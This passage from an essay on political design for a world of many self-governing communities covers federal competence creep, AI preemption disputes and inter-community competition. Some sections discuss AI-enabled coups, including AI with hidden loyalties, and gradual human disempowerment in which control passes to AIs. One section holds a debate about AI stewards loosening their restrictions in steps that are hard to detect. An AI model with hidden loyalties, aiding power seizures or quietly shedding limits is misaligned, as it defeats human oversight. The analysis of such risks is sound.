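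Researchers have begun to study how to prevent a small group from taking over such systems. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three dangers: AI that openly obeys one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable systems. They recommend measures including independent audits, strong security, wider access to capable systems and rules that forbid AI to help with a coup. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic likewise asks them to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

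Such refusals would be valuable, but the AI needs a way to distinguish a rescue from a seizure. When the enforcer sends machines to free people from the congregation, the elders will call it an invasion. Whoever trains the AI to make that distinction gains some of the power the rule was meant to restrain.

Dividing control of the enforcing system would reduce that risk, but it would also let some communities block the rescue of trapped members. Suppose nine communities each hold a key and five must agree before the system acts. A would-be ruler then needs five keys, and any five communities can block a rescue. If seven must agree, seizing the system becomes harder, but three communities that trap their members can protect one another indefinitely.

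### Which solutions weaken the paradox?

Conditional benefits and asylum weaken the paradox most, because they deter communities from trapping people or make it harder, without putting anyone in command of every community. Mutual enforcement also weakens it, because a different group can act in each case without a permanent ruler. Mutual enforcement is likely to work best among a few communities that trade heavily with each other and can see what the others are doing.

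A central enforcer only moves the problem from the elders to whoever commands the enforcer. Shared infrastructure moves it to the people who can change the code or switch off the machines, though fewer disputes may then require force. AI makes enforcement easier under any of these arrangements, but it also makes a central system much more rewarding to capture.

The milder methods have the least effect on communities that need little from outsiders and guard their borders well. In 2005, according to Pregelj, only Cuba and North Korea still lacked the benefits Jackson–Vanik offered. People under such governments may need rescuing more than anyone else. An archipelago would have to either leave them there or maintain a force that could reach them, and a force able to defeat a well-armed community could also threaten the others.

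## Does a thin global layer stay thin?

A global layer strong enough to free trapped members could seize power, but it could also grow into a government through a series of lawful steps, many of them sensible. Lawyers call this "competence creep", because "competence" is the European term for a legal power.

An archipelago's global layer would begin with two tasks, keeping the peace and protecting exit. At least six mechanisms could add to them:

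- **Its own court interprets the limits.** When a community complains that the layer has gone too far, a judge who belongs to the layer decides.
- **Its goals are broader than its listed powers.** A charter that lists three powers but also mentions "free movement" invites officials to do whatever free movement seems to need.
- **One task requires another.** To protect exit, officials must know who belongs where, so they need a register of members, and then common rules for proving identity.
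- **Crises justify new powers.** An epidemic brings emergency taxes and staff, and some of them stay afterwards.
- **Money buys what orders cannot.** The layer can pay communities to adopt a rule that it has no authority to impose.
- **Losers appeal upwards.** People who lose an argument at home, or dislike a neighbour's law, ask the layer to overrule it.

### From home-grown wheat to home-grown cannabis

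The US Constitution lists the powers of Congress, including the power to regulate commerce "among the several States". In 1941 a federal programme to keep wheat prices up limited Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, to 11.1 acres of wheat. He sowed 23, harvested 239 extra bushels and faced a penalty of $117.11. He argued that such a small farm had no close connection with trade between states.

In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a farmer's argument that Congress's power over interstate commerce didn't cover wheat he grew for his own use. A farmer who grows his own wheat doesn't buy any, so home-grown wheat competes with wheat on the market. One farm's effect is trivial, but the Court added up the effects of all farmers in the same position.

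On this reasoning, almost any activity becomes a national matter. One family that teaches its children at home has no noticeable effect on outsiders, but a million such families together have one. If a global layer added up effects in this way, communities would have little left to decide.

The same reasoning also did much good. In *Katzenbach v. McClung* (1964), the court let Congress ban racial segregation at a barbecue restaurant in Alabama, partly because the restaurant served meat from other states. A narrower reading of the commerce power might have left the restaurant's Black customers dependent on Alabama's legislature for protection.

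The Supreme Court did not strike down another major federal law for exceeding the commerce power until *United States v. Lopez* (1995), more than fifty years after *Wickard*. The law banned guns near schools. The government's lawyers argued that guns cause crime, that crime damages education, and that bad education weakens the economy. A five-to-four majority refused to "pile inference upon inference" in a way that would give Congress a general police power.

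Ten years later the court retreated. California allowed seriously ill people to use cannabis on a doctor's advice, and Diane Monson grew six plants for herself. County officers found that she was obeying state law, but federal agents destroyed the plants after a three-hour standoff. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), six of the nine Supreme Court judges sided with the federal government. They asked only whether Congress had a "rational basis" for thinking that home-grown cannabis affects the national market, not whether it does. Justice O'Connor, dissenting, wrote that the decision "extinguishes" California's experiment.

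In practice the experiment spread, and about forty states now allow medical cannabis. Congress can ban the drug, but it cannot order state police to enforce the ban, and there are few federal agents. From 2014 Congress also barred the Justice Department from spending money to obstruct state medical cannabis laws. A central authority that relies on local officials for enforcement can therefore have much less power in practice than it has in law. A global layer that used AI for enforcement would depend much less on local officials.

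### Following the money

In 1792 Congress debated a bill to compensate cod fishermen for a tax on salt. James Madison warned that if Congress could spend money on anything it considered good for the general welfare, it could "take the care of religion into their hands", pay teachers in every parish and take over children's education. As Cogan recounts in *The Budgetary Impact of the Abandonment of Federalism* (2024), Congress renamed the payment from a "bounty" to an "allowance" and passed the bill.

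Cogan calculates that federal spending on matters Madison would have left to states and individuals rose from 2% of the economy in 1950 to 14% in 2019. He uses Madison's reading of the clause as the standard, although Alexander Hamilton read it much more broadly. Much of the money also goes to individuals as benefits, and such payments need not stop a state from governing itself.

Older figures give some support to the idea that crises enlarge the centre. Wallis, in *Government Finance and Employment*, estimates that federal revenue per person rose from $3.32 in 1860 to $9.82 in 1870, after the Civil War, and was still $5.74 in 1890. But local revenue grew faster over the whole period. The federal share of all government revenue rose from about 46% in 1860 to 56% in 1870, then fell to 36% by 1900.

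The lasting shift toward federal spending came after 1930. Schuyler's *A Short History of Government Taxing and Spending in the United States* (2014) reports that state and local spending rose from 9.1% of the economy in 1930 to 14.8% in 2012, while all government spending rose from 12.1% to 35.6%. The state and local share of government spending therefore fell from three-quarters to about two-fifths, even though state and local spending had grown relative to the economy. Federal spending did not grow steadily, however. The Economic Policy Institute's *Historical government spending as a percent of GDP, 1969—2018* puts it at 20.4% of the economy in 1969 and 19.6% in 1995, while state and local spending rose from 8.9% to 12.2%.

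Federal grants to states and localities give Congress influence over matters it does not directly control. They came to $1.1 trillion in 2024, or 17% of federal spending, according to the Peterson Foundation. In 1984 Congress voted to withhold some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and within four years every state had complied. The Supreme Court upheld that condition, but in 2012 it ruled that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money for refusing to expand the programme.

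### Europe's growth through law

The European Union spends only about 1% of its members' income, so it is a thin layer by that measure, but it has grown mainly by making rules. Article 114 of its treaties lets it harmonise national laws for the internal market if a qualified majority of governments agrees. Article 352 lets it pursue a treaty objective even where the treaties give it no specific power, if every government agrees. The EU's predecessor, the European Economic Community, passed environmental laws under earlier versions of these articles in the 1970s, before its members added an environmental power to the treaties in 1987.

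Businesses contributed to this growth. In 1979 a German importer persuaded the Court of Justice to overrule a German minimum alcohol requirement that kept out a French blackcurrant liqueur. Such rulings made it harder for countries to keep their own product standards, which gave governments a reason to want common ones. The euro is an example of one task leading to another. After the debt crisis that began in 2009, governments concluded that a shared currency needed shared supervision of large banks, and the European Central Bank took on this role in 2014.

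The Court has sometimes resisted. In 2000 it annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because forbidding advertisements on ashtrays and café parasols did little for trade between countries, though it later upheld a narrower ban. In 2025 it struck out parts of a minimum-wage law because the treaties expressly exclude pay from the relevant power. But it has never annulled a law for breaching subsidiarity, the presumption in favour of acting locally. Judges seem to find an explicit exclusion easier to enforce than a general presumption.

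National parliaments have their own check, the yellow card. They have eight weeks to object that a proposal breaches subsidiarity. Each of the 27 parliaments has two votes, one per chamber if it has two chambers, for a total of 54. If objections reach a third of the votes (18), or a quarter (14) for proposals on police and criminal justice, the European Commission must reconsider the proposal and may then keep, change or withdraw it. Parliaments have reached the threshold three times since the system began in 2009.

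| Proposal | Votes against | Votes needed | What the Commission did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on the right to strike, 2012 | 19 of 54 | 18 | Withdrew it, but denied any breach of subsidiarity | No law |
| European Public Prosecutor, 2013 | 18 of 56 | 14 | Kept it | A group of willing countries created the office in 2017 |
| Pay of workers posted abroad, 2016 | 22 of 56 | 19 | Kept it | The Union adopted a revised law in 2018 |

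The totals were higher in 2013 and 2016 because the Union then had 28 members. The Commission's annual reports for 2017 to 2023 list no fourth card. The one apparent success is doubtful, since the Commission said it had withdrawn the strike proposal for lack of political support. The 2016 card shows that a dispute about central power can also be a dispute between neighbours. Ten of the eleven objecting countries were in central and eastern Europe, and many of their workers took jobs in richer countries, where governments such as France's wanted stricter rules.

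### Federations that kept or returned power

Paolo Dardanelli, John Kincaid and colleagues compared six federations from their foundation to 2010: Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States. Power moved towards the centre in every one except Canada, and more in lawmaking than in public finance. Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and colleagues scored the authority of regional governments in 42 countries from 1950 to 2006 and found that it had grown in most of them and shrunk in very few. The two findings are compatible, because many of the countries in the second study began with strong central governments. An archipelago would begin with a weak one, so the second study offers little reassurance that its global layer would stay thin.

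Canada's original constitution also gave the centre strong powers. The federal cabinet could annul provincial laws and did so more than a hundred times, but it has not used the power since 1943. Until 1949 the final court of appeal was the Privy Council in London, whose judges were independent of both levels of Canadian government and often favoured the provinces. Quebec's distinct identity, and later the possibility that it would secede, discouraged further centralisation.

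Switzerland relies more on voters than on judges to limit the federal government, since judges may not strike down federal statutes. A constitutional amendment needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. The federal government's authority to collect income tax and value-added tax expires at the end of 2035 unless voters and cantons renew it. Swiss lawmaking has still become more centralised, but the cantons raise much of their own money and carry out many federal laws themselves.

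A central authority can also return a moral question to local control. The United States banned alcohol nationally in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933, leaving states to choose. Mississippi kept its own ban until 1966.

The political scientist Jenna Bednar explains in *The Robust Federation* (2009) why no single safeguard is enough. The centre may encroach on the states, but states may also neglect their duties or shift burdens onto one another, and a safeguard against one of these can make another worse. Structural safeguards, such as a chamber that represents the states, make it harder for the centre to act. Party politics can tie national leaders to local ones. Courts can identify a violation, and voters can punish it. Governments can also retaliate against each other, up to secession or war, but this is too drastic for small violations. The milder safeguards catch small violations early,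 and the threat of harsher ones gives them force.

Several imperfect safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 40% of encroachments. If their mistakes are independent, only about 6% of encroachments get past all three. If one party controls the court, the upper chamber and most local governments, they may all miss the same 40%. Adding safeguards also produces more false alarms, so Bednar's mild responses matter, because delaying a good law with a yellow card does less damage than seceding over it.

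### The fight over state AI laws

American states began regulating AI before Congress did. The technology trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without a new statute. His executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), created a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws and told agencies to consider similar conditions on other grants. Its reasons included a race with foreign adversaries and the claim that some state laws reach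 beyond state borders.

Companies also appealed to higher authorities. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case, as National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any judge had ruled. In Utah, the White House told state senators that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans. The bill then failed in the state senate, Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Creating a task force cannot by itself displace a state law, as Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out, but the prospect of a conflict with the federal government may be enough to make a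 state back down.

By early December 2026 Congress still had not overridden the states. A draft bill in June would have stopped states for three years from regulating how developers build models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. The draft defined the federal government's concern narrowly. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that a risk would count as catastrophic only if a model could foreseeably kill or badly injure over 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The harm would also have to come from the model helping someone develop a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight.

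The FRONTIER Act, the successor to the draft's safety rules, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the bill, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Her Republican co-author had not accepted the change, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

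A federal minimum of this kind, called a floor, seems to suit an archipelago because communities can always do more. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective". Suppose a state requires chatbots to tell parents when a child mentions self-harm. The law would give the child more safety but less privacy, so whether it is above or below the floor depends on which the judge values more.

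The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a more ambitious theory. The executive order had asked it to explain when a state law that makes AI models alter "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deceiving consumers. In July 2026 the commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC answered that the commission has no such authority. If the theory succeeded, federal officials enforcing a consumer law would decide which of AI models' answers are true.

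The European Union has gone further by ordinary legislation. Its AI Act of 2024 is based mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and the preamble rules out national restrictions on developing, selling or using AI systems unless the Act expressly allows them. National governments keep control of national security, may protect workers more strictly and may refuse to let their police use live facial recognition. Italy has since required parental consent before children under fourteen use AI. A national ban on AI companions for children under twelve, like the town's, would be stricter, and a supplier could argue that the Act forbids it, though it is unclear whether that argument would succeed.

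### Three rulings on the companions

All these disputes depend on the meaning of a few words, such as "commerce", "protective" and "truthful". In an archipelago the most important words would be "harm", "member" and "exit". Whoever interprets them would decide much of what the arrangement was supposed to leave to communities.

Suppose a family leaves the online network, moves to the town and plans to delete its AI companion. The network, which believes companions are moral patients, asks the global layer to forbid this as a harm. If the judge agrees, the town must protect beings that it regards as appliances. If the judge refuses, any member can escape the network's most important rule by leaving first.

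Suppose a family from the congregation lives in the town. The congregation gives every child a companion from the age of three, and the town forbids companions for children under twelve. Their four-year-old daughter cannot obey both. If residence decides which community she belongs to, a religion spread over many cities can practise only where the local council permits it. If faith decides, the town's ban does not bind families whose church requires companions, and other parents can avoid the ban by founding a church of their own.

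Exit is no easier to define. A nineteen-year-old asks to leave the congregation after talking to an outside AI adviser for several weeks, and the elders claim that the adviser manipulated her. Her friend wants to stay, but the friend's father, who has left, claims that the congregation's AI companion manipulated his daughter. If a judge accepts both women's stated wishes, the companion's sixteen years of steering count as ordinary education. If the judge examines how each woman formed her wish, the judge needs a standard for a sound upbringing and probably access to years of private conversations. Examining only those who want to leave would let the elders delay every departure.

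Declining to rule would let whoever has physical control win, so it would not be neutral. The family would delete the companion, the town would confiscate the four-year-old's companion, and the elders could keep the nineteen-year-old.

### A judge or a ruler?

A defender can reply that deciding three cases is very different from running three communities. A ruler can choose any subject and pursue a plan, whereas a limited judge waits for a complaint, answers only the question raised and gives reasons. She does not choose what the congregation preaches or how the town runs its schools.

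That difference is real, but waiting for complaints does not preserve it. The European Court of Justice has no army and cannot start a case, yet it reshaped national law by ruling on cases brought by importers and other litigants. In *Wickard*, the US Supreme Court enlarged federal power by deferring to Congress, so a judge who merely defers to an ambitious executive is no protection either.

Several rules would help to keep the global layer's judge from becoming a ruler:

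- The charter could define harm narrowly, with numbers where possible, and list subjects such as religious doctrine that the layer may not touch.
- Communities, not the layer's executive, could appoint the judges for single long terms, and the judges would control neither the treasury nor the armed force.
- New powers could expire unless communities renew them, as Swiss federal taxes do. The basic protection of exit should not expire, because communities that trap their members would vote against renewing it.
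- Communities could refuse to lend their officials to the layer, except to release someone who wants to go.
- A large majority of communities could reverse an interpretation. American states did this in 1795, when they amended the Constitution after the Supreme Court had let a private citizen from another state sue Georgia.

These rules would also slow the layer down in an emergency, and a large majority could use its power of reversal to define exit so narrowly that it protects nobody. Bednar's point about independent safeguards applies here, because the rules would act as a single safeguard if a few communities chose the judges, supplied the soldiers and controlled the vote on reversals.

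The judge could also decide as little as possible. In the first case, she could let the family leave but order it to return the companion to the network instead of deleting it. The family would lose what the town considers a piece of software, and what the network considers a member would survive. The judge would not have to decide whether companions are persons. She can't make a similar ruling for the four-year-old, because the child either has a companion or does not.

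## Would an archipelago survive competition and unequal power?

Even a judge who decides as little as possible needs communities to obey her, and the strongest may see no reason to. A community in an archipelago could lose its independence in three ways. A stronger community could conquer it. Its neighbours could grow so much faster that it loses all influence without being attacked. Or its members could gradually adopt an outside culture until nothing distinctive remains. A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a closed border keeps out missionaries but slows growth by cutting off trade.

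### Conquest

Before he turned to utopia in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asked what would happen if there were no state and people paid private agencies to protect them. Sooner or later, two agencies would disagree about which of their clients was in the right. Nozick thought only three outcomes were worth considering:

- The agencies fight and one of them always wins. The loser's clients are badly protected, so they switch to the winner.
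- Each agency wins the battles close to its own headquarters. People living under the wrong agency move or switch, and a border forms.
- The agencies are evenly matched. To avoid constant fighting, they agree to obey a common court.

In each case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system that settles disputes and enforces rights. The value of protection, unlike that of most products, depends on how strong other people's protection is. A slow car still gets its owner to work, but a weak protection agency is of little use against a strong one, and it gets weaker as its customers leave.

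The anarchist economist Murray Rothbard disagreed, according to a Libertarianism.org commentary on *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He thought competing agencies could remain stable without any of them dominating, and that trouble would begin only if an agency or a coalition tried to become a monopoly. But an archipelago has to worry about one of its members or a coalition attempting this.

Nozick's argument allows for several small states with borders between them, so it does not show that one community would conquer all the others. Whether one could depends largely on how quickly force weakens with distance. Suppose a community with a strength of 100 at home attacks one with a strength of 60 that is 600 kilometres away. If the attacker loses 10 for every 100 kilometres its forces travel, it arrives with 40 and fails. If it loses 5, it arrives with 70 and wins. Drones and cyberattacks lose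 little force with distance, so they put the weaker community at greater risk.

Distance doesn't protect congregations or online networks, because their members live among everyone else. These communities would need a common court or a strong protector.

New weapons have changed small states' prospects before. In 1494 a French army invaded Italy with cannon that quickly broke down medieval walls. Italian engineers responded with low, thick walls and angled bastions, which made sieges slow again. But the new walls were very expensive, so they mostly helped states that could pay for them. Siena started building them in 1553, ran short of money for soldiers, and lost its independence in 1555. The historian Charles Tilly estimated that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900, though marriages, inheritance and better tax collection also contributed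 to the decline.

Imperial law and rivalry among the great powers protected small states in the Holy Roman Empire, allowing them to last longer than they could have by military strength alone. But in 1803, under French pressure, the Empire dissolved more than a hundred of its smaller territories and gave most of them to larger neighbours.

AI could recreate Siena's problem. If only the newest models can find and repair software flaws as fast as an attacker's models exploit them, a small community has to buy its defence from whoever makes those models, and is safe only as long as that supplier remains friendly.

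Nozick also considered an agency that openly robs people. Other agencies might unite against it or boycott its clients, although he thought a boycott would work only if very little could be kept secret. He expected such an agency to have a harder time than a state, because its victims would feel no duty to obey it. But AI would make a conqueror, like an exit enforcer, less dependent on willing cooperation.

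The danger may also begin inside one community. In their report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson and colleagues warn that one AI project may get far ahead of the others, or that a few people may control a leading project from within. The post announcing the report, *AI-enabled coups*, adds that similar dynamics could let someone take over the world as well as a country. A community's rules about who commands its AI therefore affect everyone else's safety. An archipelago would normally leave a community's form of government to its members, but if the strongest community has weak rules, the others have good reason to want a common standard.

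### Being outgrown

A community can also become powerless without losing any land or wealth. Suppose two communities each start out producing 100 a year, and one's output grows at 2% a year while the other's grows at 10%.

| Years | Slower community's output | Faster community's output | Faster community's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 122 | 259 | 68% |
| 30 | 181 | 1,745 | 91% |
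| 60 | 328 | 30,448 | 99% |

After 30 years the slower community is 81% richer than it was, and its members may be content. But its small share matters when the two communities compete for the same thing. The faster one can outbid it for land, energy and computer chips, or spend more on weapons than the slower one's entire output.

This puts pressure on communities to drop values that slow growth, which are not always the values that use the most output. Suppose one community spends a tenth of its output on festivals but otherwise grows as fast as its neighbour. If the two started equal, its remaining output is about 47% of the combined total and stays at 47%. Suppose another community refuses to overwork digital minds or copy them freely, and so grows at 9% instead of 10%. Its share of the total falls from half to 43% after 30 years and 29% after a century. Religious festivals may therefore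 survive competition better than kindness to digital workers. The town's ban on companions for small children would probably do little to slow its growth, unless children raised with companions turned out to be far more productive.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a more extreme possibility. When countries all grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes don't change. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which produce more output, and its growth rate may keep rising. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to size, and two economies of 60 and 40 start by growing at 3% and 2% a year. After 30 years their sizes are 600 and 100, and the larger one's share of the total has risen from 60% to 86%. Under this formula the larger economy's output would become infinite a few years later,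 so actual growth could follow the formula only for a while. Forethought describes its conclusions as tentative, and notes that most economists do not expect such an acceleration.

Countries that trade freely with one another grow more as a single economy would, so a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest if the rest traded with one another. To do so, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already produce more than half, and Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share alone through its lead in AI.

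A winning bloc might not stay united, however. If 100 equal members split 51 to 49, the 51 could outgrow the others, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might prefer a rule that prevents any group from outgrowing the rest. But a bloc with a shared ideology might expect to hold together, and a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

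Copying is a better reason to expect followers to keep up. An American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and Germany would then have the robots. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading, which would mean blocking sales its own companies wanted to make. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects secrets to become much easier to keep once AIs do the research, because no human would know enough to leak them. In that case, even a small nation with a long enough head start might outgrow everyone else.

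Catching up is possible but can take a very long time. Japan and South Korea grew quickly by adopting technology that others had developed, but Mali did not. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, income per person in Britain was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, even though technology spread in the meantime.

### Life beside a giant

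The German Empire of 1871 was a federation of 25 states, and about three-fifths of its people lived in one of them, Prussia. Prussia's king was the emperor, and its prime minister was normally also the imperial chancellor. In the Bundesrat, the council of the states, Prussia had 17 of 58 votes, far below its share of the population. But 14 votes were enough to block a constitutional amendment, so nobody could reduce Prussia's power without its consent.

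The small states survived and kept their own rulers, schools and churches. Bavaria also kept its own post office and peacetime control of its army. Germans could move from one state to another. This looks fairly good for an archipelago with a dominant member, but Prussia had already chosen which neighbours would survive to join. After winning a war in 1866, it annexed Hanover, Nassau, Frankfurt and Electoral Hesse, which had all been on the losing side.

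The smaller states also had little protection from Prussia's decisions about foreign policy and war. They could not reform Prussia's voting system, which gave the rich far more weight than the poor until 1918. A dominant member may not care how its neighbours worship or teach, and can leave those matters to them while still deciding whether they go to war.

### Gradual disempowerment

In Prussia's time, even the most powerful governments needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need is a large part of why economies and states serve human interests at all. About 60% of American output goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI does most of the work, people lose their wages, much of their influence as customers, and the power to strike. Governments that can tax AI profits and use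 machines as police have less reason to listen to citizens.

All of this could happen without any AI plotting against anyone. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on human oversight to lose business to firms that don't, and countries that rely on human officials and soldiers to fall behind countries that rely on AI. People might still grow richer while losing influence over what happens. In a worse case, AIs would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford to live.

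Competition between communities would be one of the forces pushing people out of decision-making. The right to leave would also do less to protect those who stay. Leaders treat members well partly because they lose workers and taxpayers when members leave. If machines do the work and generate the tax revenue, leaders may be glad when members leave.

Goldstein and Salib reply, as they do about space, that trade and competition wear away early advantages such as Standard Oil's, and that an owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes. They also expect voters who lose their jobs to demand a share of AI profits. If those voters get it, they will still be the economy's main customers.

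They also dispute the comparison with oil states, where governments can ignore citizens because the state owns the oil and sells it abroad. If citizens own the AIs, the government depends on the tax they pay on the AIs' earnings. Even if one private company owned all the AI labour, voters could elect a government to tax or seize it.

Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI labour can replace people in nearly every task and that control will tend to pass to the AIs themselves or to whoever relies on them most. Goldstein and Salib assume instead that people will own much of this labour, or at least that a working democracy can tax it. They also doubt that human work will become worthless. Even if AIs are better at everything, they may be so busy with more valuable tasks that it pays to hire people for the rest. This argument fails if people and AIs need the same scarce resources, such as energy,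 because wages could then fall below what a person needs to live on. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, common in gradual scenarios of this kind, that AI progress will continue without interruption.

Goldstein and Salib's reply is more convincing for a single large democracy than for an archipelago. The American government broke up Standard Oil, but a thin global layer could not do the same to a company that dominated many communities. Taxing AI profits is also harder if the owners can move their machines to a community with lower taxes. The right of exit protects dissenters, but if it covers companies and their property, it also lets the very rich escape the redistribution that Goldstein and Salib's argument depends on.

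### Cultural absorption

A community that is safe and prosperous may still lose its way of life. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) classifies possible futures by two variables. Cultural integrity is how well communities pass on their ways of life to children and newcomers. Membrane permeability is how easily people and ideas cross community borders.

| | Borders mostly closed | Borders mostly open |
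|---|---|---|
| **Cultures hold together** | Meta-dystopian enclosure: communities last, but nobody can leave or learn from the others | Meta-utopian uplift: distinct communities last, and people and ideas move between them |
| **Cultures fall apart** | Cultural collapse: communities lose their identities, and nothing from outside can revive them | Monocultural takeover: one culture spreads everywhere and replaces the rest |

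Ramsahoye thinks the world today is somewhere between the four, with many cultures competing and no settled outcome. One culture could take over because a superpower imposes it, because everyone comes to prefer the same idea of a good society, or, without anyone intending it, because its ideas spread better than those of its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues add that once AIs write, recommend and translate most of what people read, ideas that AIs pass on easily may have an advantage. The congregation could then lose its young people to a culture that belongs to no other community.

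Communities can defend themselves by filtering what comes in, but Aaron Aggarwal describes a "symmetry problem" in which whatever protects a community from takeover also helps to trap its members. For example, the town's filter against the congregation's companions could also hide better places to live. Removing the filter frees the members but exposes the community again. Each community may close itself off out of fear of its neighbours, without anyone ordering it to. Aggarwal thinks a good outcome depends on whether defences can be selective, and regards this as an open question.

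A selective defence might block bulk messages from machines while leaving each adult a private way to ask questions and get answers from outside. Designing one for children would be harder, because they may not know what to ask.

The Amish are some evidence that a culture can last without closed borders. They live among other Americans, and anyone may leave, yet most of their children join the church and their numbers have more than doubled since 2000, to about 400,000. But large families account for much of this growth. The Amish also limit their own use of television and the internet, and they have never had to resist an AI that was trying to convert them.

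If attack proved stronger than defence in this contest of ideas, Ramsahoye would exclude cultures that try to spread everywhere, or even eliminate them. But many religions hope to convert the world, and an archipelago that eliminated them would give up the tolerance it was meant to protect. The argument is better read as a reason to invest in defences early.

### Do caring communities lose to ruthless ones?

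In a recorded conversation with an AI safety researcher known as Plex, Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, brought up Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which very powerful AIs called Minds look after human beings. Plex thought this worked only because the Minds shared values and would unite against any that turned cruel. If each Mind were out for itself, Plex thought, those that used fewer resources on people would slowly win. A rule that every ship must carry 100,000 people would not help much, because each Mind would try to comply using as few resources as possible.

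Tang largely accepted the danger that, if an aggressor arrives and nobody can punish it, those who saved their resources for fighting will defeat those who spent them on care. Both wanted a stable system at the top that stops the worst behaviour and leaves communities free below it, but they disagreed about how to achieve it.

Tang would start with communities that can defend themselves, give each a local AI steward that cares only about that community, and build cooperation up from there. Plex doubted that such stewards would stay limited. An AI with fewer restrictions earns more, so money and influence would flow to whoever loosened the restrictions, and loosening them in small steps is easier to hide than to detect. Tang cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Substitutes were not ready when its deadlines were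 set, and the deadlines forced companies to develop them. Plex answered that those chemicals were worth far less than advanced AI, and that the world had never held back a technology of comparable economic and strategic importance.

Plex's argument is hard to refute where nobody can punish aggression, but it does not apply equally to all competition. The Amish give up much productivity for their values and have no army, yet they flourish because the United States protects them. Their example supports the point on which Tang and Plex agreed. A global layer would therefore have to protect slow-growing communities from much stronger ones, which takes more power than settling disputes between equals.

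### What stability would require

An archipelago would need defences that small communities can afford. Nobody knows whether AI will make defence cheaper than attack, and even a good defence can ruin those who pay for it, as the cost of its walls ruined Siena. A shared defence would spread the cost, but the communities would then depend on whoever controlled it.

It would also have to keep slower communities from becoming powerless. In the growth example, suppose the faster community gave 5% of its output to the slower one in year 30. The slower community's income would rise by almost half, but the faster one would still have 86% of the total. Transfers on this scale could pay for a way of life that doesn't maximise growth, but they would not make the two communities equally powerful. The slower one would still need guaranteed votes and rights that do not depend on its wealth. Prussia accepted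 fewer votes than its population would have justified, but only in a system it could stop others from changing.

The hardest condition to meet is that no member, and no bloc likely to act together, can defeat all the others. A few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of the leading AI systems, and their closest foreign rivals are Chinese. Forethought treats the United States and China as the two candidates to lead. An archipelago founded today would therefore begin with two members far more powerful than the rest, and most other communities would depend on a few companies.

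Some factors limit this concentration. Advanced chips depend on specialized companies in several countries, so neither the United States nor China could quickly do without the rest of the world. Chinese developers have learned from American training methods, and some publish models that anyone can download. But governments already restrict chip exports, and Forethought thinks tighter restrictions are the most likely way for a bloc to outgrow its rivals.

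An essay in Palladium, an American political magazine, argues that no power could dominate the world for long. Without an outside enemy, its agencies, regions and industries would compete with one another until it lost its unity and its original values. Many empires have broken up in this way. The essay argues that advanced AI systems would also fall apart, partly because there are mathematical limits to how well a system can predict itself. But a system may hold together well enough without predicting itself perfectly. The breakup of a dominant power would also come too late for the communities it had already absorbed.

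Timing may therefore matter more than the exact design. Communities that don't know whether they will win have a reason to accept limits on everyone, as the example of the 51 and the 26 suggests. Neither the United States nor China is sure of winning yet, but once one of them is, it will have much less reason to accept such limits.

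## Is polycentric governance a better design?

An archipelago needs a global layer strong enough to restrain its largest members, but that strength also makes the layer worth capturing. Polycentric governance tries to do without such a layer by dividing authority over the same people among many decision centres, each of which has real independence and acts under shared rules.

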